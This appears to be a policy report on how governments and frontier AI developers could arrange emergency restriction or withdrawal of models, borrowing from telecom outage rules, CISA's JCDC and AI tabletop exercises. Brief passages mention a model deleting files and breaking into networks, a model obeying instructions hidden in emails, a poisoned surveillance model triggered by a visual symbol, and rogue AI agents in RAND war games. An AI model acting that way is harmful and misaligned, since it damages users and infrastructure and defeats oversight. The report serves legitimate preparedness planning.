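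Emergency call centres get a faster warning. When an outage could affect a 911 centre, the carrier must notify the centre's designated contact by phone and in writing within 30 minutes, and send an update within two hours of that first notice. Carriers must also confirm the contact details every year.

This timetable suits a model withdrawal well. Under a rule like the FCC's, a hospital that lost Fable 5 in June would have received a call within 30 minutes giving the reason, as far as it was known, and the expected time of return.

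The thresholds need more adjustment. An outage affecting all 100 million users of a model would pass 900,000 user-minutes in about half a second, so only the 30-minute minimum would matter. Outage rules are also based on lost service, whereas a dangerous model may be working perfectly. Officials and customers could learn of a withdrawal through these rules, but they would still need separate AI incident reports to learn the reason for it.

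Reporting can also take up time that engineers need. In May 2026, the FCC (2026) simplified the daily reports that carriers file during disasters. It replaced several worksheets with one form, added a one-click option for days when nothing has changed, and dropped the final report. A developer repairing a model would benefit from a similar form.

### Restoring essential users first

The Telecommunications Service Priority programme lets organisations register essential phone and data lines, which carriers must install and repair before others. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, says the programme serves federal, state, local and tribal governments as well as authorised private users. The two highest priority levels can include military bases, nuclear power plants and major airports. Under FCC rules, many carriers must report a 30-minute outage at such a site, however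 few users it affects. CISA says the FCC and the programme's managers can change an organisation's level as needs change. CISA also runs services that give emergency officials' calls priority on crowded networks.

The programme works because it sets repair priorities in advance. When a storm brings down a hundred cables, the repair crew can follow a list and doesn't have to decide whether the airport matters more than the water company.

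### The Canadian carriers' agreement

In July 2022, an outage at Rogers, one of Canada's largest carriers, left millions of customers without service for up to 15 hours, according to Barchart's *CRTC creates new requirements for telecom providers experiencing major outages*. York University recounts that the industry minister gave the big carriers 60 days to agree on helping one another in future outages. Twelve carriers signed the agreement, which took effect on September 9. ISED, the minister's department, published the text as the *Memorandum of Understanding on Telecommunications Reliability*.

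Under the agreement, a carrier with a critical failure can ask a competitor to carry its customers' calls (emergency roaming) or to lend staff and equipment. The request is valid only once the caller has reached a listed contact by phone. Each contact supplies a second mobile number on another company's network, since their own carrier's phones may be out of service. The carriers update the list every six months and take part in tests of its accuracy.

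The competitor may decline if helping would harm its own customers, but on request it must give its reasons in writing, within 24 hours for roaming. If the companies disagree about something urgent, their senior executives aim to meet within two hours. If the dispute isn't settled after four hours, it goes to the chief executives, who aim to meet within six hours of the first notice. On June 12, 2026, the same timetable would have given Anthropic and the government from 1 pm until 7 pm, but Commerce sent its letter at 5:21 pm.

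Several things seem to have made this voluntary memorandum effective. The minister had set a public deadline, and the carriers could expect regulation if they missed it. Chief executives signed for most of the companies. Despite its title, the memorandum works much like a contract, with binding arbitration under Ontario law, whereas the published AI memoranda have no legal force. Carriers also have less reason to hesitate before helping each other, because the carrier receiving help covers most third-party claims against the one providing it, and the companies promise not to complain to the regulator about help given in good faith. A carrier can leave on six months' notice, but not during an emergency.

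Carriers help each other in an emergency partly because each may be the next to need help. A developer that restricts or withdraws a model at a government's request lacks that incentive, because it gives up revenue and gets no comparable favour in return. The government would have to offer something else, such as quick testing of repairs or protection from customers' lawsuits.

The carriers do use the agreement. The CRTC's *Emergency Roaming and Mutual Assistance Reports* (2026) lists several reports from this year. In one, Telus asked Rogers to carry its customers' traffic. Another concerns a truck that tore down cables near Chetwynd, British Columbia, in February. These were local failures, so the agreement has not yet been tested by an outage as large as the one that prompted it.

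The voluntary approach worked less well for telling the government about outages. The CRTC, Canada's telecommunications regulator, concluded in *Mandatory notification and reporting of major telecommunications service outages* (2025) that the memorandum defined an outage too narrowly and required notice only when a carrier asked for help. It had already imposed a temporary reporting duty in March 2023. A permanent duty, in force since November 2025, requires carriers to report major outages within two hours and explain them within 30 days of restoring service. The usual threshold is 600,000 user-minutes, for example 10,000 users for an hour. The CRTC also counts an outage as major if it isolates a community with only one provider. An AI rule could do the same when a hospital loses a model for which it has no substitute, however few people work there.

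Carriers are resisting further duties. The Canadian Telecommunications Association (2026) told the CRTC in August that nobody had shown a systemic problem, and that a measure suited to rural Newfoundland may make no sense in downtown Vancouver. It criticised British Columbia for proposing 72 hours of backup power at some sites without estimating the cost or the outages avoided. It also noted that Parliament had just passed Bill C-8, which lets the government impose measures against identified threats. The association represents the companies that would pay, but it is right that regulators should specify results more than designs. For AI, a rule could require a developer to be able to end access through every route within an hour and let its engineers decide how.

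### British operators' duties

British rules combine this kind of flexibility with firm planning duties. The association cites guidance from June 2026 in which Ofcom, the regulator, accepted that different network designs can be equally resilient. But if the emergency services or central or local government ask, Ofcom's general conditions require phone operators to make plans with them for providing or quickly restoring service in a disaster. Operators must carry out the plans on request, though they may recover their costs and may insist on a promise of payment first.

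Another condition requires operators to keep phone and internet access available as fully as possible during a catastrophic failure. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 also requires them to cooperate and share information with the councils and emergency services that plan for local emergencies. Operators must also prepare for security breaches that could interrupt service, and must report significant breaches to Ofcom.

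Britain's Communications Act 2003 also allows a minister to have Ofcom suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network or communications service, to protect public safety, public health or national security. Ofcom must then let the company respond and propose a remedy, and can impose conditions to protect customers, including compensation. This power wouldn't normally cover an AI model, but similar customer protections would be a useful addition to any law that did.

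### Which features fit AI services

Telecommunications regulators had three advantages when they imposed these duties: carriers needed permission to operate, were few in number, and knew which customers were essential.

Frontier developers need no licence, so a regulator can't make emergency planning a condition of one. Britain abolished individual licences for most telecommunications companies in 2003 and instead applies general conditions to everyone in a defined category. A legislature could do the same for hosted frontier models.

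The number of companies is even more favourable. CAISI has agreements with five developers, fewer than half the number of carriers that signed in Canada, though the cloud companies that run models for others would also have to join.

Developers know much less than carriers about who depends on them. A developer may see a software company's account without knowing that 40 hospitals use the software. The CRTC dealt with a similar problem by requiring carriers that sell capacity to other carriers to count those carriers' users too, estimating the number if necessary. AI developers could ask their business customers and resellers to identify essential users.

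| Telecommunications feature | What makes it work | Does this hold for frontier developers? | What to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One office verifies shutdown requests | Few companies to notify | Yes, for hosted models | The office, with published questions |
| President can close facilities | Service depends on particular facilities | Rarely; a model can move to another data centre | Nothing |
| Outage notices | Engineers can measure lost service | Yes for a withdrawal, no for dangerous behaviour | A call to essential customers within 30 minutes |
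| Priority restoration | Essential users register in advance | Not yet | A register with published criteria |
| Emergency roaming | Phones work on competing networks | Partly; models answer differently | A tested substitute from another developer |
| Duty to plan with emergency services | The law defines who must plan | Only after new legislation | The duty and the recovery of costs |

Priority access may matter as much as shutdown because a government can more easily justify a withdrawal that spares essential users. In the earlier example of a model with 100 million users, a day offline cost $119 million, of which $20 million fell on the 1 million people in hospitals and utilities. Keeping that 1 percent of users connected would avoid about 17 percent of the loss, before counting any harm to patients. With a register, engineers could have left vetted Mythos 5 accounts running on the first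 night in June, if officials had agreed to exempt them.

A register would also help when the model stays online. During a large cyberattack, thousands of security teams might send a model far more work than its servers can handle. The developer could slow other users' requests so that hospitals and power companies get answers first, much as phone networks give priority to emergency calls.

The register would give whoever controls it considerable power, so it should have published criteria and a way to appeal. The list of companies that first received GPT-5.6 Sol had neither. Priority should also end when the emergency does, or it could turn into permanent early access for favoured companies. Attackers will try to steal registered accounts, so these accounts need stronger login checks and closer monitoring than ordinary ones.

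An exemption makes sense when the danger comes from people misusing a model. If the model itself starts deleting files or breaking into networks, hospitals in particular should stop using it. Essential users would then need an arrangement closer to emergency roaming, with another developer reserving some capacity for them. The FCC requires mobile carriers to test their roaming arrangements with one another every year. Hospitals would need to test the substitute model at least that often, because instructions that work on one company's model may fail on another's, and either company may have changed its model since the last test.

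## Placing the arrangement in an existing partnership

A standing arrangement needs someone to keep the contact directory current, call planning meetings and answer the phone at night. The US government already works with companies on cyber emergencies, so frontier developers could join an existing partnership instead of waiting for a new one. One candidate is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a voluntary partnership run by CISA in which companies and agencies jointly plan for and respond to cyberattacks. The other is a sector coordinating council, a self-governing body through which companies in one critical infrastructure sector, such as energy or health care, deal with the government.

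### How the JCDC works

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in August 2021 under that year's defence authorization act, which required it to set up an office for joint cyber planning. The office writes plans for defending against attacks and coordinates the companies and agencies that carry them out. By May 2024 it had 321 partner organisations, with direct representation from 12 critical infrastructure sectors, according to the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Optimizing CISA's Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024). The partners included Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The NSA, the FBI and US Cyber Command also take part.

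Most daily contact happens on Slack, a workplace messaging service. CISA's *JCDC FAQs* describes permanent channels for particular sectors, temporary ones for a single problem, and "always-in" channels where participants can meet immediately. Most joint efforts involve 20 organisations or fewer. Participants mark each item under the Traffic Light Protocol, a colour code for how widely recipients may share it.

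Much of this would suit a request to restrict or withdraw a model. CISA could open a small channel where the developer, its cloud company, CAISI and the NSA would all see the same evidence at the same time. CISA expects companies to send technical staff, who can act on a request faster than lobbyists can. It also promises that taking part has no effect on a company's chances of winning federal contracts. As in the model emergency clause, that promise would also have to cover companies that refuse a request. Slack runs on AWS, so it couldn't be the group's only channel.

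### What happened with Log4j

The JCDC's best-known early test was Log4Shell, the December 2021 flaw in the Log4j logging software. Within about two days, CISA formed a group of senior leaders from JCDC companies to coordinate their work and pool what they knew. Each company could see only part of the problem. For example, a cloud company could watch attackers scanning its servers, while a software vendor knew which of its products contained the faulty code.

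CISA also opened a public list of affected products that vendors and researchers could add to. On December 17, it ordered federal civilian agencies to patch vulnerable systems, protect them in another way or disconnect them. On December 22, it published joint advice with the FBI, the NSA and agencies from four allied countries.

The advisory committee credited the JCDC with "substantial value" in this case but didn't estimate how much time it saved or damage it prevented. Companies would have rushed to patch Log4j anyway, but pooling information probably helped because nobody had a complete list of the products that used it.

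Everyone in the Log4j group also wanted the same outcome. A request to withdraw a model would threaten one company's best product in front of its competitors. In June, the finding about Fable 5 came from Amazon, which develops its own models. Officials could use a wide JCDC channel to warn defenders about a jailbreak, but they should discuss withdrawal only with the developer and the companies that host the model.

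Some of the JCDC's other work is much slower. CISA's *JCDC Success Stories* includes comments from hundreds of participants on a guide to designing secure software. That work is useful, but it is little evidence of whether the partnership can settle a dispute overnight.

### What members and reviewers criticised

In February 2024, several unnamed JCDC participants complained to Politico of mismanagement, slow action on their tips and too few technical experts (The Record, *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria*). In March 2024, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that bureaucratic problems could confuse participants and hamper information sharing (Livesay, 2024, *Institute for Security and Technology offers steps to enhance CISA collaboration hub*).

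The advisory committee reviewed the JCDC more favorably that June but found some of the same problems. The committee wanted the JCDC to spend less time on policy and to publish clear membership criteria within 60 days. It also proposed a "smart Rolodex", a list of members and what each is good at, which the JCDC would test in an exercise at least twice a year.

CISA accepted all three recommendations in October 2024. Easterly (2024), in *Formal Response to Recommendations Provided on June 5, 2024*, described new channels for priority incidents and a monthly progress report to partners. The committee had asked for membership criteria within two months, but they were still under study after four. The member database was also unfinished. An emergency directory for frontier developers would be far smaller, perhaps a dozen companies, so CISA would have less excuse for letting it go out of date.

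Auditors have also questioned the wider system for sharing threat information. In 2023, Congress's audit office, GAO, recommended that CISA assess whether the government had the right mix of central and sector-specific ways to share it. The DHS Office of Inspector General later recommended that CISA decide whether to keep its automated sharing service after September 2025. Participants use the service to exchange technical warning signs, such as the addresses of attackers' computers. Neither review tested how fast the JCDC can reach a company in an emergency, which would be the most useful finding for an AI arrangement.

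### The AI playbook

CISA published the JCDC's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, after two exercises with AI companies. The playbook invites developers, suppliers and users of AI systems to share early warnings, such as reports of a new pattern of malicious activity. After an incident or the discovery of a flaw, they can share information by completing a checklist.

The checklist covers how the company noticed the problem, which AI system it affects, whether anyone has exploited it, what technical traces the attacker left, and what the company has done so far. CISA then compares the report with what other partners know. It may warn victims, work with a supplier on a fix, or publish advice that helps other organisations detect the same attack.

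Nothing in the playbook is compulsory. A company can share nothing, share only part of what it knows, or limit who sees it. CISA doesn't promise to finish its analysis by a deadline. For an emergency arrangement, the two sides could keep the checklist and add the one-hour call from the model emergency clause.

The playbook's definition of an incident also doesn't clearly cover harmful use of a working model. It covers events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that it enables or creates, or of the information on them. Theft of a model's weights would clearly count. But if someone used a jailbreak to write code for an attack on a hospital, the AI system would keep running normally, and the hospital's computers might have no connection to it. A developer could reasonably report the attack anyway, since sharing is voluntary, but the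 form should mention this kind of misuse. A jailbreak that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit the definition even less well, and CISA isn't the right agency to assess it.

### The JCDC's standing in late 2026

The JCDC lost much of its support staff in July 2025, when a contract with the technology firm ICF expired. One source told Cybersecurity Dive that the number of ICF contractors fell from more than 100 to 10. Contractors had arranged meetings, written memos and helped manage relations with other agencies, because the JCDC had only a small federal staff. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on operations but would not say what they were.

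It is unclear how many of these people CISA has replaced. Ten contractors could cover two posts around the clock, but they would have no time for other work. But the JCDC wouldn't need to staff a night desk alone, because CISA already runs a 24-hour operations centre and houses the office that verifies requests to shut down mobile networks under SOP 303. CISA's duty officers could take the first call and bring in the JCDC's specialists.

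CISA as a whole was still recovering from large workforce cuts in October 2026 (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). The agency's new strategic plan promises deeper partnerships over the next four years. In November, its acting chief also listed partnerships among the agency's priorities in an internal memo (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). Both documents state intentions, and the JCDC would need staff before it could carry them out.

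The White House has meanwhile given much of the work with AI companies to bodies other than CISA. In October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). Press accounts also did not name CISA among the agencies in the June talks with Anthropic.

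CISA could gain influence if Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make CISA's director responsible for emergency orders. For now, a developer that called only the JCDC about a dangerous model might reach people with good technical contacts but little influence over the decision. The directory therefore has to connect CISA's duty officer to CAISI and to the White House official who can decide, so that the developer doesn't have to guess who is in charge at the time.

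### Sector councils

US law treats systems and assets as critical infrastructure if losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The president decides how to divide this infrastructure into sectors, and an April 2024 memorandum lists 16. The homeland security secretary must review the list at least every five years and can recommend changes.

Each sector has a lead federal agency, such as the Treasury for financial services. The agency assesses risks, passes on intelligence and helps during incidents. Companies in the sector can form a coordinating council, choose its leaders and write its rules. Their council meets with a matching council of government officials.

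CISA sends questions of national cybersecurity policy to these councils because it wants the JCDC to concentrate on operations. That division would work for AI too. The people who run hospitals should decide whether hospitals keep a restricted model and how long a fallback has to last. They need months to settle these questions, and a way to speak for smaller organisations that will never have a seat in a JCDC channel.

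The councils' joint meetings with officials lost their exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act in March 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. The act generally requires groups that give agencies collective advice to announce their meetings and open them to the public. The exemption, in place since 2006, had let companies discuss weaknesses with officials in private.

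The sector councils survived, but some joint meetings stopped because companies were unsure what they could safely say. By early 2026, the department was preparing a replacement called ANCHOR. Whether ANCHOR gives meetings the same legal protection is important for an AI arrangement, because companies won't describe how to get past a model's safeguards, or say which hospital has no backup, in a meeting open to the public.

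Companies also launched an industry coalition, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, in May 2026, mainly to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis, according to Geller's *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (2026). A group like this could write fallback plans without waiting for the department, though it would still need officials to say when they might withdraw a model.

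The end of the advisory council matters much less for an urgent call. An official who asks one developer to block a dangerous use isn't seeking collective advice from a committee, so the law on open meetings shouldn't apply.

### Should frontier AI become a sector?

Some AI policy specialists want the government to designate frontier AI as its own critical infrastructure sector. This would give developers a lead agency and a council, and give officials a clearer reason to share intelligence with them. The best argument for the designation is that responsibility for AI is now scattered, as the talks over Fable 5 showed.

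But Congress or the president would have to require other agencies to go through the lead agency, because naming one wouldn't by itself stop a cabinet secretary from calling a chief executive. They would also have to choose between Commerce, which has the testers, and Homeland Security, which runs the emergency centres, and neither department would willingly give up the role.

Designation also takes time to produce a working partnership. The government made election systems a subsector in January 2017, after Russian interference in the previous year's election. The companies that supply voting equipment formed their council 13 months later, in February 2018. Frontier developers are fewer and already know one another, so they could probably move faster. They could also form a group within the information technology sector, for which CISA is already the lead agency. That would avoid a long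 argument about where AI ends and other software begins.

Treating a model as critical infrastructure conflicts with withdrawing it, because critical infrastructure protection exists mainly to keep essential services running. A developer could use the label to argue that its model was too important to switch off, and would sometimes be right, particularly when hospitals have no substitute. The lead agency would therefore need to do two separate jobs, protecting the servers and weights from attackers and planning for cases where officials want the model offline.

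Designation could also bring new duties. A 2022 law required CISA to write rules under which certain critical infrastructure companies must report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. Applying these rules to frontier developers would help officials learn about break-ins, but not necessarily about a jailbreak in which no computer system was breached.

Britain took a narrower approach in September 2024, when it designated data centres as critical national infrastructure. The designation gave their operators closer government support during emergencies, but did not by itself give ministers the power to switch off a model.

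### An information-sharing centre for AI

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a less ambitious step, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Many sectors already have their own centre of this kind, usually a non-profit organisation that collects warnings from its members and distributes them with identifying details removed. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the AI version, working with CAISI and the national cyber director.

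A centre like this would help customers most. If a bank noticed that a model was following instructions hidden in incoming emails, the centre could warn hospitals using the same model without naming the bank. Customers who would hesitate to call a government agency might also tell the centre about a model's dangerous behaviour.

The objection to a new centre is that developers already have several places to send the same warning. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and flaws. They can also use the JCDC, CAISI and, since the June executive order, a vulnerability clearinghouse. Adding another organisation may mean an engineer spends the first hour deciding whom to tell. A new centre would be worth having if one report to it reached all the others and it told the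 developer which agency had taken charge.

### Legal protection for sharing warnings

Both the JCDC and the sector councils depend on companies telling the government and their competitors about weaknesses. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 makes this less risky. It lets the government collect and distribute threat information and lets companies share it voluntarily, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) explains. A company that follows the Act's rules is protected from lawsuits over what it shares. The Act also exempts the information from public records requests and limits how regulators can use it against the company. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat.

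The Act protects cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. An indicator can describe a security flaw or a way to defeat a security control. Prompts that make a model write cyberattacks on power stations have a good claim to qualify as indicators, at least when the report includes the attacks themselves. Prompts that make it explain how to grow a dangerous virus probably don't qualify, because the Act concerns threats to information systems. A user's full chat history is also a poor fit, since most of it may have nothing to do with the threat.

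Companies can't count on the Act being in force. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026. It then lapsed again for several days before Congress renewed it through September, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The firm noted that the short renewals make it hard for companies to plan. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported that a stopgap funding bill then extended the Act to December 11.

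In early December, the Act had only days left. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). In November, thirty-five business groups asked for the ten-year renewal, arguing that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants restrictions on CISA in return, saying the agency's past work threatened free speech. The administration prefers a renewal without conditions.

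Information that companies shared while the Act was in force remains protected after it expires. Warnings sent after that don't get the same protection, although the ordinary exemptions for trade secrets and confidential business information would still keep some of them from the public. A developer and the government can also promise each other confidentiality in a contract, but that can't stop a customer from suing the developer, so lawyers will probably slow down the first warning after a lapse.

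An emergency arrangement should prepare for this. The two sides could agree on a minimum report that is safe to send without the Act's protection. It might include the model's name, the kind of danger, a phone number and a few test prompts that contain no customer data. The institute could start testing with that while lawyers reviewed the rest.

### Antitrust limits

Competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. The Act provides an exception for exchanging threat information and helping one another with cyber defence, but the exception doesn't cover fixing prices, dividing up customers or organising a boycott. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, counts the exception among the Act's main benefits. If the Act lapsed, companies could still point to a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal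 Trade Commission that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

Sharing a jailbreak is therefore fairly safe, but agreeing on what to do about it can be more difficult. Suppose the same technique works on three developers' models, and each hesitates to block a profitable use because customers might move to the other two. The developers may be tempted to promise that they will all block the use. That would be an agreement among competitors to limit a service, and an official's request wouldn't automatically make it lawful.

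The simplest precaution is for the official to call each developer separately and let each decide alone. If the evidence may be shared, the official can tell each of the three that the technique also works on the others' models, without passing on anyone's prices or customer lists.

Where companies need to act together, the government could use a section of the Defense Production Act that lets it sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors, with the Justice Department's approval and supervision. Participants who follow an approved agreement get a defence against antitrust claims and, for emergency actions, against breach-of-contract claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this section in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

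Under an approved agreement, developers and cloud companies could impose restrictions simultaneously and lend capacity to hospitals that lose a model. Approval takes too long to obtain during an emergency, so they would need it beforehand. The president would also have to find that there is a threat to national defence or preparedness, which seems easier for attacks on power grids than for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

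### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that would coordinate AI companies and infrastructure operators as they scan software for flaws, check the findings and distribute patches. Participation is voluntary. Soon after the order, Davis Wright Tremaine compared the clearinghouse to Anthropic's Project Glasswing and noted that the government had not yet said who could take part.

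The clearinghouse deals with flaws in the software that a model might attack, so it isn't the right place to ask for a model's withdrawal. It could still help shorten a restriction. Suppose a jailbroken model finds a serious flaw in software that controls water pumps. Officials could have the developer filter requests about that software while the clearinghouse checked the flaw and helped utilities install a patch. If most utilities installed it within three days, officials could lift the filter then, even if the developer needed another week to fix the jailbreak.

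Withdrawing the model too early could also slow the patching. The official deciding on a measure should therefore ask the clearinghouse how many organisations are exposed, when a patch will be ready and whether the people writing it need the model. Utilities often take weeks to update equipment they can't easily switch off, so three days would be optimistic for some of them.

### Who should do what

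The sector councils are better suited to planning because they can bring in hospitals, banks and utilities, which developers often can't identify among their customers. The JCDC is better suited to an urgent call about a cyberattack because it already connects technical staff from companies and agencies through channels they can use within minutes. Both would still need a few changes to accommodate the AI arrangement.

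| Task | Best place | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on fallbacks and exemptions for essential users | Sector councils | Legal protection for private meetings with officials |
| Ask a developer to act against a cyber danger | A small JCDC channel, with CAISI in it | Enough staff and a current directory |
| Ask a developer to act against a biological or other danger | A direct call from CAISI | Night cover and experts in the subject |
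| Warn defenders and essential users | The JCDC and information-sharing centres | A wording that both sides have approved |
| Patch the software under attack | The clearinghouse | Clear rules on who takes part and what stays confidential |

Under this division, CAISI would check the evidence in every case. CISA would provide the phones, the channels and the list of people to warn, but its staff wouldn't have to judge whether a jailbreak lets people do anything they couldn't already do with other tools. If CISA can't rebuild the JCDC's staff, CAISI should make every request itself and use the JCDC only to spread warnings.

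Neither partnership would let officials order a developer to do anything. CISA can issue emergency directives only to civilian federal agencies. In January 2024, for instance, it gave them about two days to disconnect vulnerable products made by the software company Ivanti. It could order agencies to stop using a dangerous model, but the developer could still sell the model to everyone else.

A sector's lead agency can sometimes issue orders, but its power to do so comes from a law separate from the partnership. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents. Congress had given it authority over transport security, which did not depend on pipelines belonging to a sector with a council. Commerce's June letter to Anthropic likewise relied on export law, and Anthropic would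 have had to obey it whether or not it belonged to the JCDC.

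## Rehearsing a withdrawal request

Rehearsing a withdrawal request can expose outdated entries in the contact directory, such as the number of someone who has left the company, because somebody has to dial the numbers. It also shows how long each step takes and whether people interpret the same clause in the same way. For example, an official and an engineer could both sign an agreement to keep "essential users" connected without noticing that the official means hospitals and power companies, while the engineer means every customer with a business contract.

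*Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on CyberScoop, argues that plans and checklists leave blind spots that only realistic exercises expose. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) similarly argues that assessments can't establish whether defences and procedures will work together during an actual attack.

Most AI exercises so far have been tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented emergency. In a live test, someone uses the real phone line or switch.

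### The JCDC's exercises in 2024

On June 13, 2024, the JCDC, CISA's partnership with companies, held the US government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, working through a cyber incident that involved an AI-enabled system, according to CISA. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia took part, as did the FBI and the NSA. CISA didn't list Anthropic or Google, though it also mentioned other firms without naming them. Cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed, according to CyberScoop (2024).

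Participants drew different lessons. Some said an attack on an AI system needs a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Another, josephtlucas, praised the exercise in *Thoughts* but suspected that each field's existing procedures could cover AI incidents. The same post called "information sharing" too broad a problem, since companies may already have enough channels and stay quiet because sharing looks riskier. Rehearsing a request to one developer about one model would be a much narrower exercise.

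In the second exercise, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tested a draft of the JCDC's AI playbook. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists objectives concerning information sharing and response plans, none of which mentions restricting or withdrawing a model. The main result of both exercises was the finished playbook.

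### Exercises in 2025 and 2026

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, ran a larger exercise on February 11, 2025, during the AI Action Summit. About 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, from some 70 companies, including large technology firms, according to ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025). In the scenario, attackers had poisoned the training data of a video surveillance model at its supplier. They used a visual symbol to make the model misbehave, and a fictional airport evacuated on a false alarm. Other attackers stole a financial company's data through a flaw in an AI office assistant.

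The participants' recommendations mostly concern organisations that build or buy AI systems. One was to identify which critical processes depend on each system, which would also help a hospital prepare for a withdrawal. But in the ANSSI scenario, no government asks a developer to withdraw a model. ANSSI has published the scenario in English as a free kit, so another organiser could add such a request.

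Three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, by the research organisation RAND Europe, UK AISI and the Canadian institute Mila, came closer to rehearsing a withdrawal request. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, an invented frontier model whose developer the players' government had funded. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a crisis. They also had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them.

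Acting against FlowGPT meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. In the second round, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and the players lost the leverage they had over a hosted model. Some proposed restricting access to FlowGPT, but the published summary mentions no developers among the players. If none took part, nobody could refuse the request on a developer's behalf or tell the "cabinet" how long the restriction would take.

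RAND's American games have the same limitation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs in which players advised the president after a cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and later learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. In every run, players wanted to shut down only the riskiest robots, vehicles and infrastructure. They doubted that the government could do this and were unsure how to arrange it with the companies.

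That finding is about machines and control systems, so it applies only partly to a hosted model. Current or former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. The researchers value such games mainly for exploring problems whose important factors are still unknown, which differs from measuring how fast a government can act.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten more exercises, with 119 participants, about viruses made with AI. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people misusing them. Girven counted 52 runs of RAND's nine scenarios by October 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. Industry leaders have joined some runs, but they spend the two hours advising the president, which doesn't give them practice at a duty officer's job.

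Other exercises have dealt with national strategy. The Canadian think tank CIGI based *AI National Security Scenarios* on a full-day session it held with the government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which US lawmakers weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan.

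Developers also rehearse on their own. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were working through scenarios for the political backlash after an AI catastrophe. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises, and Anthropic declined to comment. Curi describes planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress and mentions no officials taking part.

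| Exercise | Frontier developers took part | Withdrawal request tested | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC, June 2024 | Yes, including OpenAI and Microsoft | None reported | Draft playbook |
| JCDC, second exercise | AI companies, not named | None reported | Playbook of January 2025 |
| ANSSI, February 2025 | Technology companies, not named | No | Recommendations and a reusable kit |
| RAND, cyberattack by AI agents, 2025 | None listed | No, but players discussed shutting down machines | List of missing capabilities |
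| RAND, AI-made viruses | None reported | No, but players debated restricting models | Published findings |
| RAND Europe, UK AISI and Mila, 2026 | None mentioned | No, but players proposed restricting access | Priorities for governments |
| Companies' own planning, 2026 | Yes | None reported | Not public |

None of these exercises shows any sign that an official asked a developer's own staff to withdraw a model. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Britain's October plans for AI security include new incident response. Introducing it would be a good occasion to rehearse such a request.

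### What repetition adds

Cyber Storm, the US government's national cyber exercise, began in 2006. The ninth round, in April 2024, had over 2,200 participants from federal agencies, states, critical infrastructure companies and other countries, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024). They practised responding together to an attack that exploited badly configured cloud services.

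A programme repeated every couple of years can train people who have joined since the last round and check whether earlier repairs worked. Repetition also catches faults that appear only sometimes. Suppose a developer's duty officer misses one night call in five. A single test call would have an 80 percent chance of missing the problem. With monthly calls, the chance of a year passing without a missed call is 0.8^12, or about 7 percent, if the calls are independent. A monthly phone call takes almost no time or money, so it makes sense to practise that step far more often than the rest.

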